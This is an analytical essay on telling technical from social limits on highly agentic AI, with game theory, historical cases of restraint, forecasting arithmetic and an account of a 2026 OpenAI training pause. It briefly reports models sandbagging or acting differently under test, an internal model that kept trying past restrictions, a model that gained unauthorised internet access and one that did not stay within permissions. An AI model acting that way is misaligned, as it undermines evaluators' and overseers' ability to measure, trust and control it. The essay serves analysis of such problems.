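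The financial results put less pressure on firms than the growth in use might suggest. The share of respondents who credited AI with any contribution to their organisation's operating profit stayed at 37%, and about one in five had limited their use of AI because of its running costs. About twice as many respondents expected AI to reduce their workforce last year as now report that it did. So the game's score of 0 for holding back alone is probably too pessimistic for an ordinary company, which can wait a year and buy a cheaper agent.

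Demand for autonomy is stronger in software. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 31% of large organisations were scaling up coding agents, and that nearly a third of all respondents' organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it with such agents. In a later study, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. AI companies are software companies, so demand is strongest among the people who decide whether to build more autonomous AI.

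### How promises have held up

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this from a developer that thinks it is in the prisoner's dilemma, where holding back alone scores 0. A developer with a large lead can hold back for a while and still be ahead.

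Yet in November the company delayed its next pretraining run without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Companies seem willing to hold back alone when it delays them by weeks, but there is no evidence yet that they would do so if it meant losing their competitive position.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for limits that would apply to their competitors. A developer that preferred 6 each to 4 each, but couldn't reach that outcome alone, would ask for such limits. A market leader that wanted to slow down the companies behind it would too, and we can't tell from the proposals alone which motive matters more.

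The American government could turn the dilemma into a coordination game by raising the cost of building, but it has so far refused to. In September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The voluntary White House accord adds little to L.

Fear of China is one of the main arguments against slowing down, which makes talks between the American and Chinese governments important. Axios reported in September that they had agreed to a dialogue on superintelligence, and the United States also announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Neither limits what anyone may build, but they might help each government judge whether the other would keep an agreement. It is hard to see how verification could begin without such contact.

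*Open-weight* models, which anyone can download, also make restraint harder. No one can recall them once they are published, and whoever runs a copy decides how much autonomy to give it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. The lag may have changed since, but if it is still only months, withholding an agent keeps similar ones out of circulation for only that long.

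A longer pause by the leading companies might gain more time than this. Some open-weight developers train their models on the outputs of stronger models, so their progress would slow if those stronger models stopped improving. How much it would slow is unknown because no such pause has lasted long enough to find out.

Together, these events look more like the prisoner's dilemma than the coordination game. The attack on Hugging Face probably led developers to expect worse consequences from building agents, and brief pauses followed. A lasting limit on building would require developers in several countries to keep expecting such consequences between incidents, which no current law or agreement achieves. Limits on particular actions, such as making payments without approval, are more likely to last because customers want them and companies lose little by keeping them.

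### Three technologies that people held back

People have sometimes held back technologies that worked, so competition doesn't always win.

| Technology | What was feasible | Who stopped it | Cost of abstaining | Did the limit last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | Cloning mammals, from 1996 | Legislators, scientists and doctors | Very low | Yes, so far |
| Nuclear power | Commercial reactors, from the 1950s | Voters and governments in some countries, helped by high building costs | High | In some countries |
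| Supersonic passenger flight | Regular services, 1976 to 2003 | Regulators over land, and airlines that couldn't make it pay | Longer flights for a few passengers | Mostly, but it is weakening |

Human cloning is the most encouraging case of restraint. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only success from 277 reconstructed eggs, and a Chinese team announced cloned monkeys in 2018. There is no credible evidence that anyone has cloned a person. Dozens of countries ban it, although the United States has no federal ban and the United Nations declaration against it isn't binding.

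Countries lose almost nothing by forgoing human cloning, because few people want a clone and infertile couples have other options. A country that allowed cloning would gain no advantage over its neighbours. In the game, building was never worth much more than holding back, so a moderate L was enough to favour restraint. Highly agentic AI promises far larger gains. Even when norms are strong, one person can violate them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

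Countries made different choices about nuclear power. Austrians voted in 1978 against starting a reactor that was already complete. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while France still gets most of its electricity from nuclear power and China is still building reactors. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2019), the economists Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha estimated that the phase-out cost about $12 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from the coal plants that replaced the reactors.

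So a rich democracy can bear a large cost for decades. But Germany's restraint didn't stop other countries from using nuclear power, and some countries have changed their minds about phasing it out, including Belgium, which repealed its phase-out law in 2025. Germany could also abstain without falling under the control of countries that didn't, whereas many people in the AI industry fear that abstaining from AI would lead to that. Reactors take years to build in plain view, so a limit on them is much easier to verify than a limit on AI training.

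Restricting the use of a technology can discourage companies from building it, as happened with supersonic flight. In 1973 the United States banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land, mainly because of the noise. Concorde could still cross the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but with so few profitable routes, only British Airways and Air France bought it. No successor had entered service when it retired in 2003. The ban had been in place for half a century when the president ordered regulators to repeal it in 2025.

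Limits on what agents may do without approval could similarly shrink the market for agents that can work without it. But an aircraft manufacturer had little use for a supersonic airliner that airlines wouldn't buy, whereas an AI company can use a highly agentic system for its own research, even if no customer is ever allowed to run one unsupervised.

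## Telling a technical limit from a social one

Suppose it is 2032 and nobody has an AI system that can run an unfamiliar, year-long project by itself. People who predicted a technical limit would claim to have been right, and so would people who predicted that companies and governments would hold the technology back. The system's absence wouldn't show which group was right, but the correct response depends on which one was. Rules against such a system are unnecessary if nobody can build it, but if the rules are all that prevents it, repealing them could lead to one within months.

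### The counterfactual test

A limit is social if a well-funded developer under no restriction would have built the system, and technical if not. Human cloning is a fairly clear case of a social limit. Researchers have cloned monkeys, so a determined laboratory could probably clone a person, and there are no human clones mostly because of people's decisions.

For AI, "well-funded" should mean able to spend what the leading companies spend. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to infrastructure. "No restriction" has to mean that neither laws nor the developer's own promises stand in the way, because a company that stops itself has also made a choice. The imagined developer must also want the system, or we would mistake a lack of interest for a lack of ability.

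No such developer exists, but real companies under different rules can stand in for it. According to WPXI, Amodei says that the leading American developers usually stay within a few months of each other, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If one company held back and the others didn't, a rival should build the system within about a year. If nobody had built it after five years, one company's caution couldn't explain that, and the cause would have to be either a technical limit or restraint by everyone able to build it. This reasoning is weaker for companies that train on a leader's outputs, since they may slow down when the leader does.

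### What different observations favour

| Observation | Favours | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Several unrestricted developers stall at the same level | Technical limit | They all use the same method, and it has stopped working |
| Progress stops on the date of a rule and resumes when the rule ends | Social limit | The developer had planned to stop then anyway |
| Internal systems are far more agentic than released ones | Social limit | The internal systems cost too much to run for customers |
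| Performance stops rising as computing power for RL grows | Technical limit, at least for that method | The test has become too easy to show further gains |
| An agent does much better in a sealed test without its approval rules | Social limit | The sealed test is easier than real work |

Developers have appeared to stall together once before. Willison (2024), summarising an essay by Narayanan, Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl, wrote in December 2024 that no large company had made a convincing leap in the two years since GPT-4. This suggested that adding more data, parameters and training time had stopped working. No rule had caused the stall, so it was reasonable evidence of a technical limit, but only on that method. OpenAI's o1, trained with large-scale RL, had a time horizon about ten times as long as GPT-4's, and its successors had much longer ones. A shared stall is therefore weak evidence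 of a limit on highly agentic systems in general until developers have tried other methods too.

Developers could also stall together by agreement. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they could monitor AI much better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no report of another developer agreeing. If all developers agreed, their models would level off at about the same point, just as they would at a technical limit. Observers would have to know about the agreement to explain the pattern.

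It is also hard to tell whether two companies have reached the same level. Pachocki wants to compare them partly by perplexity, and published OpenAI's figures on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. The figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for a recent model. But the test text comes from OpenAI's private code, so other companies can't repeat the measurement. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that companies train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, and that their figures aren't available.

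Flattening returns from RL would be strong evidence of a technical limit if they appeared at many companies. Goedecke discusses one reason to expect them, which is that training on longer tasks takes more computation, but adds that progress doesn't seem to have slowed much so far. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, estimates that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

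That prediction is useful because it gives both a cause and a date. But companies also began pausing their training in 2026, so either the cost of RL or the pauses could explain a slowdown in 2027. If the cost is responsible, growth should slow gradually at every company that spends heavily on RL, including those that never paused. A slowdown caused by the pauses should occur mainly at the companies that paused, and growth there should recover afterwards.

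### Agents that hold back

If developers train a model to ask permission, their decision to limit its autonomy can look like a lack of ability in the model. OpenAI reports that when a restriction blocked its earlier models, they stopped and returned to the user, while a newer internal model often kept trying. An outsider who saw only the earlier models couldn't tell whether they were unable to think of another approach or had learned to check with the user.

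Evaluators can tell a technical limit from a social one by running the sealed test described earlier and automatically approving every request. Suppose an agent finishes 30 of 100 long tasks, fails 20 and stops to ask for permission in the other 50. If it finishes 40 of those 50 with automatic approval, its score rises to 70%, which means the first score missed most of its ability because it stopped to ask. If it finishes only five, its score rises to 35%, so waiting for permission had little effect on the first score.

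Sometimes automatic approval won't be enough, because training has made the agent give up altogether. Evaluators could then fine-tune a copy on examples of persisting with a task, using none from the test. If a few hundred examples are enough, the agent probably had the ability already. If it needs months of RL on long tasks, the ability was missing, and we have to ask whether that training hadn't been done because of its cost, a decision against it, or some other reason.

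Models that behave differently when they recognise a test create a similar problem. A model might look less agentic than it is because it acts more cautiously than it does at work, or does badly on purpose (*sandbagging*). A model trained on scored tasks may instead look more agentic than it is, because it persists more when it expects a score. Evaluators can compare test results with records of real work, provided the tasks are similar. They can also fine-tune the model on a few correct solutions, because a model that already has a skill should improve faster than one that has to learn it. Finding that a model was sandbagging would count against a technical limit, since the more capable system would already exist.

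### Secrecy and tests that are too easy

A highly agentic system inside a company would refute the technical claim, but only people who knew about the system would know that. In October 2025, Altman said that OpenAI had no complete internal system significantly more advanced than its public ones, according to The Decoder. If that was true, its public models were a good guide at the time to what it could build.

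Anthropic's released models were a poorer guide in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's 11-week study covered three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. In informal polls, staff estimated that the most capable one made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae. But the internal models also affected the benchmark results. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Including the internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

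Company reports don't necessarily close this gap. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions to METR's report, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

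Secrecy can hide technical failure too. A company whose new agent works badly could claim to be withholding it for safety, and outsiders would struggle to disprove that claim.

METR also looked for obstacles that could stop Anthropic's progress over the next 12 months. This is close to what the counterfactual test requires, because it concerns what a well-funded developer could do if it kept going. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of significant obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data, but had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of these obstacles had changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis, so outsiders can't check it.

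Even without secrecy, a test that is too easy can make steady progress look like a stall. Suppose a test consists of four-hour tasks, and a model's success follows METR's curve with β at 1. When the model's horizon grows from 20 hours to 200, its score rises from 83% to 98%. When the horizon grows tenfold again, the score rises only to 99.8%. A chart of the scores would show progress almost stopping, even though the horizon was growing as fast as before.

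This already affects METR's longest measurements and a test of how well models do without written reasoning. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the model came close to the maximum score, so its horizon could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour. Evaluators can recognise this problem from the failures, because few are left near the top of a test, whereas models at a real limit keep failing many of the same tasks.

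Ordinary use may also understate what models can do. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that fairly simple improvements in scaffolds would make models significantly more useful on very large tasks than they are in widespread public use. If models stop becoming more useful to customers, the reason might therefore only be that nobody has built a better scaffold.

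### High costs and combined limits

A high cost can be partly technical and partly social. Suppose a developer will spend up to $10 billion on a highly agentic system. The computing power costs $7 billion, and the security and audits required by law cost another $5 billion, for a total of $12 billion, so the developer doesn't build it. The developer would build it without the legal requirements, so the limit is social by the counterfactual test. But if the price of the computing power fell to $5 billion, the developer would build the system with every rule still in place, so anyone relying on the rules to prevent it needs to watch that price.

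Even the cost of computing power is partly social, because export controls and local opposition to data centres can raise it. Developers would also have to spend some money on security even if no law required it, because they lose money if someone steals their models.

Technical problems can also lead to social limits. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its permissions. Making a persistent agent respect its permissions is a technical problem, but a developer that didn't care could have released the model anyway, so the limit on its release was social. Brendan Halstead, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, thinks that problems with alignment and with models' judgement about what is true could become the main obstacle to automating coding. If agents were so untrustworthy that their work was useless even to a reckless developer, the same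 kind of problem would be a technical limit.

One limit can also hide another. Suppose a rule stops agents after 40 hours of unsupervised work, and they would fail badly after 60. While the rule is in force, only the social limit is visible. Lifting it would let agents work for about 20 more hours before the technical limit stopped further progress. A complete ban on training such agents could hide a technical limit for decades, because nobody would run the experiment that might reveal it.

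### One probability, two kinds of advice

The chance that highly agentic systems appear by some date is the product of two others:

P(they appear) = P(they can be built) × P(people allow them, if they can be built)

Two hypothetical forecasters, Ana and Ben, both give a 56% chance that highly agentic AI will be built in time, but for different reasons. Ana thinks there is a 56% chance that someone can build it in time, and is certain that people will allow it. Ben thinks there is an 80% chance that someone can build it, and a 70% chance that people will then allow it.

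| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| They can be built | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| People allow them, if they can be built | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| They appear | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| They appear if all restraint ends | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| They appear if the technical obstacles are solved | 1.0 | 0.70 |

On Ana's view, existing restraint achieves nothing, so defending it is pointless. Someone who wants to prevent these systems would need new restrictions, and should prepare them before a technical breakthrough makes the systems certain. On Ben's view, existing restraint matters a great deal, because losing it would raise the chance of these systems being built from 56% to 80%. Ana would advise a company that wants to sell such systems to invest in research, while Ben would advise it to spend more on convincing regulators and customers that its agents are safe.

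If the date passes and no such systems have appeared, Ana concludes that nobody could build them, since she had ruled out prevention. Ben had given a 20% chance to a technical limit and a 24% chance (0.8 × 0.3) to people preventing systems that could be built. He now thinks a technical limit is about 45% likely (20 / (20 + 24)).

A single observation can shift those odds. The rule is to multiply them by how much more likely the observation is under one explanation than under the other:

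new odds = old odds × P(observation | technical) / P(observation | social)

Suppose Ben learns that four developers, working under very different rules, have been stuck at the same level for two years. He thinks this would happen 60% of the time if the limit were technical and 15% if it were social. The observation is four times as likely under a technical limit, so his odds of a technical limit become 80 to 24, or about 77%, up from 45%. These figures are also invented.

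The result depends heavily on what caused the stall. If all four developers were near the maximum score on the same test, they would appear stuck whichever explanation was true, and Ben should stay at 45%. He also shouldn't count the four developers as four separate pieces of evidence, because companies that use similar methods tend to get stuck together. Multiplying his odds by four for each developer would wrongly put them above 200 to 1.

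### The September 2026 pause

OpenAI's September pause is a small example of progress stopping for a known period. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after it stopped. The question is whether OpenAI would have kept training if it had ignored the risk.

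Training would almost certainly have continued to work if OpenAI hadn't paused it. The company paused after a model gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have, which is not a sign that training had stopped working. It then patched software, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, none of which would have helped a model that had stopped learning. OpenAI had also paused RL for safety reasons in August, when it wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased models in September or October, so the pause didn't coincide with a general halt in the industry.

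The dates of the pause and restart are weaker evidence than they look, because they show when OpenAI trained its models, not how good they became. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an 11-day pause shortens a model's horizon by at most about 7%, and METR's estimates for recent models are far too uncertain to show so small a difference. OpenAI also barred internet access when it restarted, so if its agents had then learned more slowly, the cause could have been the new restriction or a technical limit.

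Most of the evidence also comes from OpenAI itself. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay critical of AI companies, makes this complaint about Anthropic's later delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining starts. The essay still accepts that the schedule changed, since Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share offering documents, where a false statement carries legal risk. Such claims deserve more trust than a blog post. The companies also know little about one another. OpenAI says it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

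So the pause was a brief social limit. It isn't evidence of whether RL will reach a technical limit later, because OpenAI stopped for another reason and then resumed.

### What forecasts assume

Forecasters of AI progress often don't say whether they allow for people slowing it down. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software engineering. Such a system isn't quite highly agentic by the working definition, but it would probably need many of the same abilities.

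In a later update, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that it hadn't been clear about what it was forecasting. Its supplementary materials had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about these, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that their future forecasts would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, which they consider more informative than guessing how much people will slow it down.

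Halstead, for example, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. Under the new condition, these are estimates of the first factor in the formula above. Anyone who uses the 60% as the chance that the system will exist by 2030 is assuming that nobody delays it.

The condition is hard to apply fully because the forecasters' data come from a world where people already restrain AI to some extent. One of their three methods extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. If customers refused to let agents act alone, revenue could lag behind ability, and the method would give a later date than technical limits alone would imply. The forecasters give more weight to another method, based on how much AI speeds up programmers, but a company's approval rules can reduce that speedup too.

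Expert panels usually forecast what will happen in the world as it is, so their forecasts account for possible bans, pauses and lack of demand. Comparing forecasts by different people can't separate expected restraint from doubt about the technology. Suppose a panel gave a 45% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030. The panel might agree with Halstead's 60% and see a 75% chance that people allow the system in time, since 45% divided by 60% is 75%. Or it might be more doubtful about the technology than Halstead and expect no restraint, as Ana does.

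A panel could ask its members how likely it is that a well-funded developer under no restriction would build the system by a given date, and then how likely it is that someone actually will. The same people would have to answer both questions. The AI Futures Project could do something similar with its model, which now simulates the leading company's training run and can be used to estimate how much a policy that reduced computing power would slow progress.
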